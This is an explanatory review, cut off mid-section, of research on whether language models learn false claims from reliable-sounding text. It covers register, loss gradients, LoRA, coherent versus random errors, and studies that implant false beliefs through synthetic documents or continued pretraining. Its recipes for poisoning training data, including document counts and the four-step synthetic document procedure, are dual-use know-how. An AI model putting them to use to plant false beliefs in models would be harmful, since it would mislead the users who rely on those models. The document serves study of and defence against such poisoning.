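# Do language models learn false claims from web text that sounds reliable?

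## What does it mean for a model to absorb a false claim from reliable-sounding text?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting the model until its predictions improve. Some of that writing is false, and some of the false writing reads like science or journalism, either because someone wrote it to look that way or because scientists and journalists make mistakes. Researchers have begun to test how such text affects a model, and whether the scientific or journalistic style contributes to the effect.

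Take an invented claim: two grams of fennel seed a day sharpen a healthy adult's night vision within two weeks. A journal abstract, a news item and a forum post might put it like this:

- Daily intake of 2 g of fennel seed improves low-light visual acuity in healthy adults within 14 days.
- Two grams of fennel seed a day gives healthy adults sharper night vision in just two weeks.
- ok so if ur a healthy adult just eat 2g of fennel seeds a day, two weeks and you see way better in the dark

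All three have the same content, which is the claim they make about the world. They differ in register, the style of writing that belongs to a setting. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues apply this term from linguistics to models' training text in *Register Always Matters* (2025). The English web collection they used holds about 404 billion tokens (word pieces used to measure text) of news, 314 billion of discussion forums and 695 billion of wikis and other information sites. A model trained on text like this therefore sees a large amount of each register.

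A source marker is a named person, institution, journal or website that a text presents as the origin of its claim. None of the fennel sentences has one. Adding "According to the Nordic Journal of Vision" to the start of the forum post would give it a source marker without changing its sloppy register. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) varied register and source markers separately. They wrote biographies of invented people in several styles, with facts that conflicted between styles. For example, Olivia Hamilton is born in Nanjing in the newspaper-style biography and in Paris in the novel-style one. In other tests, they kept the style plain and began the text with "According to" and the name of a made-up newspaper.

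Register and content are rarely so easy to separate in real texts. An abstract usually includes a sample size, a measured effect and a hedge or two, all of which are content. If a comparison of registers includes these details in only one version, it measures the effects of register and content together.

### How a model learns from text

A language model receives text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

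Training uses the same prediction. The training program feeds the model the opening of a real passage, checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model slightly so that this probability would be higher another time. The penalty that drives the adjustment is the next-token loss:

$$\ell_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on the text before it. If the model gives "vision" a probability of 0.5 after "fennel seed improves night", the loss is about 0.69. If the probability is 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. The adjustment changes the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network affect one another. In 2025 the leading models had more than a trillion weights and had trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according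 to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

Developers build language models in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Pretraining, the long and expensive stage, gives the model its broad stock of information and produces a "base model". Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller body of text. Developers may fine-tune on sample questions and answers to make a model behave like an assistant. They may also fine-tune on plain documents with the same next-token loss used in pretraining, which is called continued pretraining. Companies can use continued pretraining to update a model with newer text, but Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) point out in *Layer of Truth* that newly collected text inevitably mixes verified facts with speculation, error and coordinated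 misinformation. Continued pretraining is also the closest inexpensive way for a laboratory to reproduce how a model first learned from the web.

Even so, adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of computer memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a shortcut, the low-rank adapter, which many experiments on false text rely on. A model's weights sit in large matrices. The shortcut leaves an original matrix $W$ untouched and adds the product of two thin ones:

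$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than one percent as many, and training changes only those. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Thinking Machines explains that adapters learn less efficiently than full fine-tuning once the training set exceeds what they can store. If a small adapter fails to pick up a false claim, the reason may be the adapter itself, so the result is little evidence of how a model would respond to full training.

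In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a procedure called synthetic document fine-tuning. They had a language model write academic papers, news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all presuppose one chosen claim. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned a chat model on the mixture, using a low-rank adapter and a pretraining-style loss.

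### Training on a text and reading it in a prompt

A false text can also reach a model through its prompt, without any training. A prompt is the input that a user or another program gives to a finished model, and it can contain whole documents. The text doesn't change the model's weights and influences the model only while it remains in the prompt. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes both prompting and fine-tuning. The model computes a temporary memory from text in the prompt and uses it to make predictions. Fine-tuning writes the text into the weights, and the model later makes predictions without the text in its prompt.

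Assistants that look things up on the web can repeat false claims from the pages they find. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, recall that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading online sources. The problem there was how Alexa selected its sources. Tian and Rizoiu instead study what happens when false documents are in the training data and affect the model's weights, and nothing in the later prompt hints at them.

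Reliable-sounding style could work quite differently in a prompt and in training. With the fennel abstract in its prompt, a model has the claim, the technical wording and any journal name available when it answers, and it can say "according to this abstract" without endorsing the claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, try to get a model to treat facts in its prompt as its own knowledge, and they score an answer containing "the provided facts say" as a failure. After training, the abstract is no longer available to the model, which may have learned the claim with or without its attribution. So a model could defer to abstracts in a prompt and still learn no more from abstracts than from forum posts in training, or the reverse.

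### What counts as a belief

When researchers say that a model believes a claim, they usually mean that it behaves as if it did, and Sutradhar and Roger define belief in almost those words. The term means a stable tendency to answer and act as though the claim were true, whether or not the model has inner experience.

Some critics think even this goes too far. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with how the trained system achieves it. Evolution favoured whatever spread human genes, yet humans track the truth about some things because doing so helped spread those genes. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text. This reply shows only that models could have something like beliefs. To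 find out whether a model does, Herrmann and Levinstein would look inside it for a representation of truth that is accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and that the model uses to produce its output.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) study belief using only a model's responses. They give the model 16 requests about each case, some for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a bet at stated odds. They infer a single number between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief, from some of the responses, then check how well it predicts the rest. For fennel, one would ask how likely the effect is, whether to fund a trial, and whether to accept a bet on its outcome. "Belief" is a useful description if one number accounts for all the responses, but not if each response depends on how the request is phrased.

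This behavioural definition suits the question of false web text because a model affects users through its behaviour. But a model can learn to act as if a claim were true without believing it, so some researchers also measure how deeply the model holds a belief, by challenging it or by reading its internal activity.

The meaning of "stable" matters because a model can pass one kind of test and fail another. The easiest test is to give the model "Daily intake of 2 g of fennel seed improves" and see whether it continues with "low-light visual acuity". A model that passes may only have memorised a string of words. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) mentions a well-known example of how narrow such learning can be, in which a model trained on "B's mother is A" fails to answer "Who is A's son?"

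Answering a question asks for more, since the words of the question need not match the words of the document. Churina and colleagues measure the answer as a preference between two candidates, a true one $y^+$ and a false one $y^-$, after a question $x$:

$$\Delta = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that the model assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. The model still might not produce the false answer when writing freely, because some other reply may be much more probable than either.

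A model may also act on the claim when nobody has asked about it. Slocum and colleagues use the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, where the usual figure is 350°F. One test is to ask the model for the temperature directly, and another is to have it write the code for a smart oven and check which temperature it uses. For the fennel claim, the equivalent of the oven test would be to request a packing list for a night hike. Tian and Rizoiu call a mismatch between what a model answers and what it then does an "audit gap", and an experiment that asks only direct questions cannot detect one.

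Researchers often report results as a belief rate, the share of test answers that agree with the false claim rather than the true one. They calculate it in different ways, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable. If a model gives 100 answers, 45 might follow the false claim, 30 the true one, and 25 might be unclear. Slocum and colleagues leave out unclear answers, which would make the rate 60 percent. Churina and colleagues keep a separate category for them when classifying written answers, which would make the false share 45 percent.

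### Three questions that are easy to run together

To test whether false text changes what a model believes, Tian and Rizoiu use a matched truthful control. This is another copy of the model trained on the same text in the same order, but with the true claim in place of the false one ("The capital of France is Paris" instead of "The capital of France is Berlin"). Comparing the model before and after training would not be enough, because any further training shifts its answers somewhat. In the fennel case, the control would train on the claim that the seeds do nothing for night vision. If the copy trained on the false documents then recommends fennel to night drivers and the control does not, the false text has changed a belief. If that copy can finish sentences from the documents but gives the same advice as the control, it has learned little more than some of their wording.

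Testing whether a reliable register makes the change larger requires a different comparison, between models trained on false abstracts and models trained on false forum posts. Both sets of documents must make the same claim, match in number and total length, and have no source markers. A higher belief rate after training on the abstracts would be evidence that register has an effect. Equal rates would be evidence against it, even if both were high, since a model might absorb false claims however they are written. The test questions also need to be in more than one register. Otherwise, a model trained on abstracts may score higher on belief only because the questions sound like abstracts.

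If a model learns false claims more readily from abstracts than from forum posts, it may be treating scientific prose as a sign of truth, or it may simply find abstracts easier to learn from. An abstract states its point in regular, compact wording, while a forum post may bury it in chatter. Li and colleagues had the first explanation in mind. They suggested that if the content of novels keeps conflicting with the rest of the training text, a model might come to discount anything written in the style of a novel. To test this explanation, researchers could train a model on a collection in which the forum posts agree with everything else and the abstracts do not. If the model then learned new claims more readily from forum posts, it would be using style as evidence of reliability. If it still learned more readily from abstracts, however unreliable they had been, the likelier explanation would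 be something in the prose itself, or a habit from pretraining too strong for the new data to change.

A model can also absorb a false causal claim from text that reports only an association. "Adults who eat fennel seed have better night vision" reports that two things go together, perhaps only because fennel eaters are younger. "Fennel seed improves night vision" says that one causes the other. A model trained on the first sentence may later endorse the second. If it does so more often after training on abstracts than on forum posts that report the same association, the scientific wording is leading it to treat an association as a cause. If it does so equally often after both, it is still confusing association with cause, but not because of the wording. If it warns a person with poor night vision that starting to eat fennel seed may do nothing, it has distinguished the association from the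 causal claim.

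## Does next-token training reward truth, frequency or consistency?

Next-token training adjusts a model in the same way whether a sentence is true or false, because neither the text nor the loss marks which sentences are correct. Yet models often favour true answers, even on subjects where their training text contradicts itself. This depends partly on how often each answer appears and, it seems, partly on how predictable the errors are.

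### What the loss does to a single token

Before it gives probabilities, a model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

With this formula in place of $p$, the loss becomes $\ell_t = -z_{x_t} + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Its gradient is the rate at which it changes as each score changes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the result:

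$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = x_t]$$

The last term is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. To lower the loss, training raises the actual token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability.

Suppose a model reads "Fennel seed improves" and gives the next word, "night", a probability of 0.01. The loss is 4.61 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms), and the upward push on "night" is 0.99. Later, in the stock phrase "in healthy adults", the model gives "adults" a probability of 0.8, so the loss is 0.22 nats and the push is only 0.20. A model that already writes fluent scientific prose therefore learns little from the stock phrases in one more abstract, and the strong pushes come from the words that carry a surprising claim.

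If a web page says that fennel improves night vision, next-token training pushes the model towards predicting those words just as strongly whether the claim is true or false, because no term in the loss measures its truth. Machine learning researchers often call the actual next token the "ground-truth token", but as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) notes, the dataset alone determines which token that is.

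Register can still affect the push indirectly, because the words before a claim help set its probability. If "night" is more probable after the opening of an abstract than after the opening of a forum post, the abstract will push "night" less. That could mean that the model learns less from the abstract, or that it already treats the claim as more credible in that setting. The formula doesn't show which, because it describes only the scores at one position, and those scores depend on weights that the model also uses for other text.

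Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how learning a surprising word affects a model's output in other contexts. They trained models from three families on 1,320 short texts, one per experiment, each containing one of 12 keywords. After training on a text that said people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The less probable the keyword was before training, the more it spread to other contexts, and the spread became marked below a probability of about one in a thousand. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce this pattern.

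Sun and colleagues tested whether surprise was the cause by rewriting 48 of the texts that spread most, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword less surprising. The typical spread fell by 75 percent in Google's PaLM 2 and by 50 percent in two other models, although the models still learned the original text. This is good evidence that a surprising word has wider effects than an expected one. It is weaker evidence about belief, because a model that calls sand vermilion is using a learned word where the original claim gave no reason to.

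A model may give a token a low probability, such as 0.01, because it is unsure what comes next or because it is nearly certain of a different token. The upward push on the actual token is 0.99 in both cases, but the downward push on the other tokens is distributed differently. If a hundred other tokens share the remaining probability equally, each gets a push of about 0.01. If one token has almost all of it, that token gets nearly the whole push. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the second case a "confident conflict" and argue that it makes models forget other things. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics lowered one small model's average on general tests from 81.1 to 76.5. When they left the most confident conflicts out of the loss, the forgetting nearly disappeared.

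A claim that Berlin is the capital of France would produce such a conflict in almost any model. The fennel claim probably wouldn't, since few models can make confident predictions about fennel and eyesight. But Diao and colleagues fine-tuned on correct solutions, so the damage they describe comes from training on text that conflicts with the model's predictions, whether or not the text is right.

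### When texts disagree

Training on a single passage always pushes the probability of its next token towards 1, but passages that share an opening can continue differently. If 60 percent continue with answer A and 40 percent with answer B, the average push on A's score is $0.6 - p_A$, which is zero when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the general result that, for any target distribution $Q$, the gradient of the loss with respect to token $v$'s score is $p_v - Q_v$. With ordinary text, $Q$ is how often each continuation occurs, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces those frequencies.

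*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that four models fine-tuned on pairs of conflicting facts gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, gave them 0.43 and 0.41 on average. When the training text had no conflict, the same kinds of model gave the single answer a probability between 0.60 and 0.66.

A model that copies frequencies will favour the truth where people state it more often than any particular falsehood, but will repeat the falsehood where people usually get the matter wrong. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) observed this early in *TruthfulQA*, using 817 questions that some people answer falsely. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person, and larger models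 generally did worse. But according to a 2025 follow-up, *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, scores now seem to rise with size, even in base models.

When the true and false versions of a claim are equally common in the training data, frequency can't explain a model's preference for the true one. To test for such a preference, an experimenter has to control the whole training set.

### Random errors and coherent errors

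In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Both solutions were step-by-step derivations in the same format, so the models could not favour the correct one because of its frequency or register. The structure of the errors varied between training sets.

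One problem was to simplify $3(2x + 5) - 4x$, which equals $2x + 15$. In the random condition, the wrong solution contained an arbitrary slip in one step and might end in $2x + 11$. In the coherent condition, the wrong solutions to all problems of a type followed the same false rule, so someone who knew the rule could predict every wrong answer, which was impossible with the random slips. For this type the rule was $a(b + c) = ab + c$, which gives $2x + 5$.

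The usual test for a preference for correct answers checks whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased. For example, a model might have learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but be unable to tell which of ten possible errors a problem will have. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct answer is ten times as probable as any one error, so the model passes the test, even though it puts half of its probability on false answers. With $N$ possible errors, each gets $0.5/N$, so the model passes whenever $N$ is at least 2.

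This also matters for experiments on false documents. Churina and colleagues calculate a difference $\Delta$ that compares one true answer with one false one. This measures preference fairly if the documents repeat a single false answer, but overstates the model's preference for the true answer if they contain several false ones.

Krestnikov instead listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem and added up their probabilities:

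$$s = \frac{c}{c + f_1 + f_2 + \cdots + f_N}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, $f_1$ to $f_N$ are the probabilities of the $N$ possible wrong ones, and $s$ is the correct share.

A model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50 percent on this measure, however many forms the error can take. The table shows averages over four training runs for each model size. M stands for million weights.

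| Model size | Random errors: correct share (%) | Random errors: pairwise wins (%) | Coherent errors: correct share (%) | Coherent errors, equal lengths only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5M | 18.6 | 71.7 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12M | 31.6 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26M | 44.1 | 89.2 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86M | 59.0 | 87.4 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

When the errors were random, the 86M model had a real but modest preference for the correct solution, at 59 percent compared with a baseline of 50 percent. In the pairwise test, the figure was 87 percent. A second set of problems, made with a different generator, gave 59.4 percent at the same model size, close to the original 59 percent.

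The low shares in the smaller models don't mean that they favored errors, because small models put some probability on wrong answers they never saw, and this adds up over a long list of wrong answers. Krestnikov estimated the effect by training models on correct solutions alone, where a perfect score would be 100 percent. The 86M model scored 99.7 percent and the 3.5M model only 64.1 percent. The effect could therefore hide a small preference for the truth in the smallest models. On the second set of problems, that preference was already visible at 12M.

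Models of every size failed to prefer the correct solution when the errors were coherent. The shares are slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together. The shares were closer to 50 percent on problems whose solutions had equal lengths. An earlier version of the paper attributed the shortfall to the simplicity of the false rules, but Krestnikov has withdrawn that explanation.

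When the 86M models wrote freely, they solved 52.8 percent of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5 percent after training with coherent ones. Some of this gap could arise without any preference for the truth. The model writes the most probable answer, and if many false answers split their half of the probability, the correct answer can easily be more probable than any one of them. Either way, random errors are less harmful to a person who only wants the right answer.

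### Does a simpler rule win?

Krestnikov began with an explanation based on compression. A model with a low next-token loss can compress its training text into fewer bits, so training resembles a search for a short description of the text. Correct mathematics follows from a few rules, but random errors have to be stored one at a time, which takes many more bits. A coherent false rule takes about as few bits as the true one. On this account, a model should favour the truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated.

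Two experiments at first seemed to confirm this. One increased the number of false rules and chose among them at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47 to 79 percent, but the correct share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent, because the new rule had only divided the false answers' probability among more strings.

The other experiment kept a single false rule and made it longer. The rule added an offset to the first product in each problem, taken from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. As the table grew, the 86M model's preference for the correct solution rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent when measured against the one false answer in the training text, but fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent when measured against all the answers the table could produce. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that this preference grows with the length of the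 false rule, and now treats compression as a possible interpretation that the experiments didn't establish.

The version with one table entry is an exception to the main result. It adds the same number to the first product every time, so it is completely consistent and gives only one false answer per problem. The correct solution still kept 55.6 percent at 86M and 62.6 percent at 3.5M, so consistency alone doesn't guarantee that an error will do as well as the truth. The reason may be that this rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the derivation correct, but Krestnikov has not tested an explanation.

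Another experiment, the learnable-selector control, counted errors the same way in every condition. Each problem had a fixed family of about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers, and every model was tested against the same kind of family. The conditions differed only in how the one wrong answer to each problem in the training text was chosen. In one condition it was chosen at random, and in another it was determined by the last digit of one number in the problem, through a table of ten offsets that the model could learn.

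These models were larger, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. When the errors were picked at random, the correct answer's share was between 54.5 and 56.8 percent. When one digit determined the error, the share fell to between 43.1 and 44.7 percent. When the error depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6 and 49.2 percent. Making the errors more predictable removed the correct answer's advantage, even though the number of possible errors stayed the same.

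In the one-digit condition at 474 million weights, the correct answer still had a 65.1 percent share against the false answer that the rule selected, so the result doesn't establish that the models came to prefer the false system. The correct answer's overall share was low because other wrong answers had probability too. The models may have been less sure of the arithmetic, which Krestnikov couldn't rule out because the conditions used different sets of problems.

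### Consistent stories on the web

False claims on the web resemble the random condition when they are scattered, as when a hundred pages about fennel each get the dose, the duration or the plant wrong in a different way. They resemble the coherent condition when the pages all repeat the same false story, such as that two grams of fennel a day sharpen night vision in two weeks. A model can learn that story as one pattern, and the loss does not obviously discourage this. Both coordinated misinformation and honest mistakes that later writers copy from one source take this form.

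Frequency has a strong effect when the errors are consistent. In Krestnikov's smallest model, when 60 percent of the solutions followed one false rule, the false solution won 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent it won 90 percent. These comparisons are fair because there was only one false answer. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86M models still gave the correct one a probability of 36.1 percent, while copying frequencies would give it 20 percent.

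Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the coherent version, every name changed by one fixed scheme, so France always became Japan and Paris became Tokyo. Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 45.9 to 48.7 percent of held-out pairs. This suggests that models fail to filter out coherent errors in prose as well as algebra. The comparable figure for random name changes was about 70 percent, but it is weak evidence because there were far too many possible false paragraphs to add up.

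Unlike these, a real falsehood on the web can be consistent with itself and still clash with other things the model has learned. In another of Krestnikov's experiments, the false solutions came with checks that linked them to other kinds of mathematics. The correct solution then won 70.9 percent of comparisons in the smallest model and 60.5 percent in the 86M model, up from 47.2 and 51.4. Krestnikov has only pairwise scores for this experiment, so the true effect may be smaller. If the result holds, training would be less likely to correct a false claim when little else in the text depends on it, as with a claim that fennel affects night vision.

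These models are all small, the largest having about 3 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics. They also learned the true and false versions together from the start, whereas a model fine-tuned on false documents may already have learned the true version. Because both versions shared one format, these experiments can't test whether formal wording gives a claim an advantage, which Li and colleagues report it does.

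### How a model comes to separate true from false

The training loss has no term for truth, but a model can sometimes lower its loss by keeping track of what is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) starts from the idea that false statements tend to occur together. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to also call the Earth flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second one better.

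They tested the idea with artificial texts of four tokens: a subject and its attribute, then another subject and its attribute. An example would be "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". In a fraction $\rho$ of the texts both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. If the model can tell from the first attribute which kind of text it has, its loss on the second falls by

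$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

for a very large set of attributes. The saving is greatest when half the texts are true, at 0.69 nats. When 99 percent are true it is only about 0.06 nats, but that was enough.

The models learned in two stages. Within about 1,000 training batches, they had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them confidently even when the first half of the text was false. Their internal activity separated true texts from false ones along a single direction only after about 7,500 batches. At around the same time, they became less confident in the memorised answer whenever the first half was false. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same order when they trained small models on simple factual sentences in English.

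They looked for signs of this in Llama 3 8B, a Meta model trained on ordinary text. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct ending of the next sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal activity in the "true" direction raised the probability again. So the direction affects the model's answers, at least for the one type of fact tested.

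Whether false statements cluster on the web is less certain. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of 2,913 news articles in which pairs of "certain-false" events occur in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. That label marks events that an article says did not happen, such as a strike that workers called off. The figures therefore show that denials cluster in news articles, which is only indirect evidence that false claims do.

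Ravfogel and colleagues also define truth narrowly, as the attribute that occurs most often with a subject in the training text. If most pages about fennel and night vision repeated the false claim, a model could learn to treat it as true and to treat pages that denied it as less reliable. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concludes that models' internal representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance, so the separation between true and false claims may also be shallow.

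More pretraining doesn't steadily make a model better at separating what is true from what sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of the OLMo 3 models from different points in pretraining. They gave each copy a prompt containing obviously true and obviously false statements, labelled as such, and then asked it to label statements that sound false but are true, or the reverse. One was that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, which is true. A model that had learned from the examples to label statements by how true they sound would get these wrong.

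Performance on this test rose and fell from one copy to the next, although the pretraining loss looked stable. On an arithmetic test in the same study, the model with 32 billion weights scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens, zero after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and deeper ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text partly determines which one the model uses.

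Fine-tuning gave equally unstable results. When Wen and colleagues trained different copies of a model on the same insecure computer code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, while others became slightly less likely. An experiment that fine-tunes a single copy on false abstracts could be unreliable in the same way, because a copy from slightly earlier or later in pretraining might learn more or less of the false claim.

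## How much false text does it take to change a model's answers?

Krestnikov's models had not already learned the true answers. When a model has, false text has to displace them. In one experiment, several hundred short passages per fact were enough, while another needed thousands of full documents on a single claim. The amount depends on the claim and on what else the model trains on at the same time.

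### Changing the share of false text

Churina and colleagues chose 52 well-established facts, mostly from general knowledge, mathematics and chemistry. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate a believable wrong answer for each fact and checked these answers by hand. For example, the tiger replaced the cheetah as the fastest animal, and 78 replaced 79 as the atomic number of gold. They put the true and false answers into large numbers of short passages, then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, on those passages. Depending on the run, 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent of the passages had the false answer.

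When a tenth of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. When half were false, they gave it 27 to 33 percent of the time. When 90 percent or more were false, they gave it more than 55 percent of the time, and the largest model reached about 64 percent. The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55 percent whenever at least half the passages are false, but the detailed results support that figure only for the 90 and 100 percent runs.

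Roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version, and this fraction changed little as the share of false text grew. When a tenth of the training passages were false, the 3-billion-weight model gave false answers 8 percent of the time, correct answers 64 percent of the time, and answers that matched neither version 28 percent of the time. Of the answers that matched one version or the other, 11 percent were false, close to the share of false passages in training. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give about this result, although some of the errors may have existed before this training. For example, one model answered "no" before the training when asked whether a puck is what hockey players hit back and forth.

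The training text contained only passages about these 52 facts, so when a tenth of the whole text was false, a tenth of the text about each fact was false too. On the web, these two shares can be very different. Pages claiming that fennel sharpens night vision would be a tiny part of the web, but could be most of what people have written about fennel and eyesight.

Each run had about 12,000 training steps of four passages each, or roughly 900 passages per fact. If the false passages were evenly spread across the facts, even the run with one-tenth false text would have had about 90 false passages per fact and more than 800 true ones. Because the total stayed about the same, each additional false passage replaced a true one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more false passages from the effect of fewer true ones.

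The rate of false answers stayed level for long stretches of training and then rose quickly. In the runs with only false text, a shift was visible after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with about 100,000 tokens, but their stated batch size of 1,024 tokens a step makes it about a million, or somewhat less if short passages left part of each batch empty. The scoring may exaggerate the jumps, since it records a gradual change in a model's preference only once the model favors the false answer over the true one. That would explain a sudden change on one question better than it explains many questions changing at around the same time.

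The study used a method called the logit lens to locate the change inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the logit lens converts the internal activity after any one layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. On the cheetah question, the 3-billion-weight model trained on false text scored "cheetah" above "tiger" until about layer 28 of 36. At the last layer, "tiger" was ahead by 11.5 points, whereas in a copy saved early in training, "cheetah" was ahead by 4.5.

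Averaged over all 52 questions, the false answer led by 7.3 points at the last layer after training on only false text, and by 1.5 points after training on text that was half false. Churina and colleagues suggest that training mainly disrupts the model's final steps and leaves its stored knowledge in place. But the averages in the middle layers were near zero, which is poor evidence that the correct answer survives there. Copying activity from an uncorrupted copy of the model into the trained one restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8 percent of cases, and worked best in the late layers. Activity in those layers already contains most of the answer, so this result doesn't show where the change took place.

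The passages were written in five registers: social media, encyclopedia, news, forum and academic. The models trained on all five together, and Churina and colleagues report no results by register in the main text or appendices, so the experiment doesn't show whether false claims work better in some registers than in others.

Passages in different registers also differed in content. For the false claim that hockey players hit a ball, the sample news item is about a street hockey tournament to which players should bring a rubber ball, which is correct for street hockey. The academic sample makes the claim about hockey in general and adds that the ball is made of vulcanized rubber and has standard dimensions. If the academic passages had produced more false answers, the extra detail could have been the reason.

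### Building documents around one claim

Slocum and colleagues instead concentrated on a single claim at a time and surrounded it with supporting detail. Their synthetic document fine-tuning has four steps:

1. They describe, over several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, including background, reasons and consequences. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, this could include why bakers prefer that temperature.
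2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, then thinks up specific documents of each type and writes them. It also criticizes and revises each draft.
3. They put a short marker at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in answer to unrelated questions.
4. They fine-tune a chat model on the mixture with a low-rank adapter, leaving the marker out of the loss.

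In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 web pages and 40,000 documents about a false claim. The documents were about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. The researchers did this for each of 24 false claims, some far easier to believe than others. One was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

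They also trained models on 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Answers usually began to agree with the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With so few sizes tested, the threshold could be anywhere in that range. At 10,000 documents, belief rates on direct questions were already high for technical falsehoods and invented recent events. For claims that contradict basic science, belief rates kept rising up to 40,000 documents. A year later, Sutradhar and Roger trained for a single pass on 10,000 documents for each of the 25 claims they implanted this way.

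Many of these documents can be repeats. Slocum and colleagues kept the length of training fixed and replaced 40,000 documents, each seen once, with 2,000 documents seen about 20 times each. This made little difference for the more plausible claims, but for one of the least plausible, the belief rate fell from 80 to 50 percent. Two thousand documents can therefore be too few or nearly enough, depending on how often the model trains on them.

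The amount of false text needed also depends on the size of the adapter. An adapter with a rank of 1, rather than the usual 64, learned much less from a single pass over the 40,000 documents, but it learned the claims after ten passes. Documents that stated the claim directly and agreed with one another were more effective than vague or inconsistent ones. Changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference.

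### Claims the model already finds plausible

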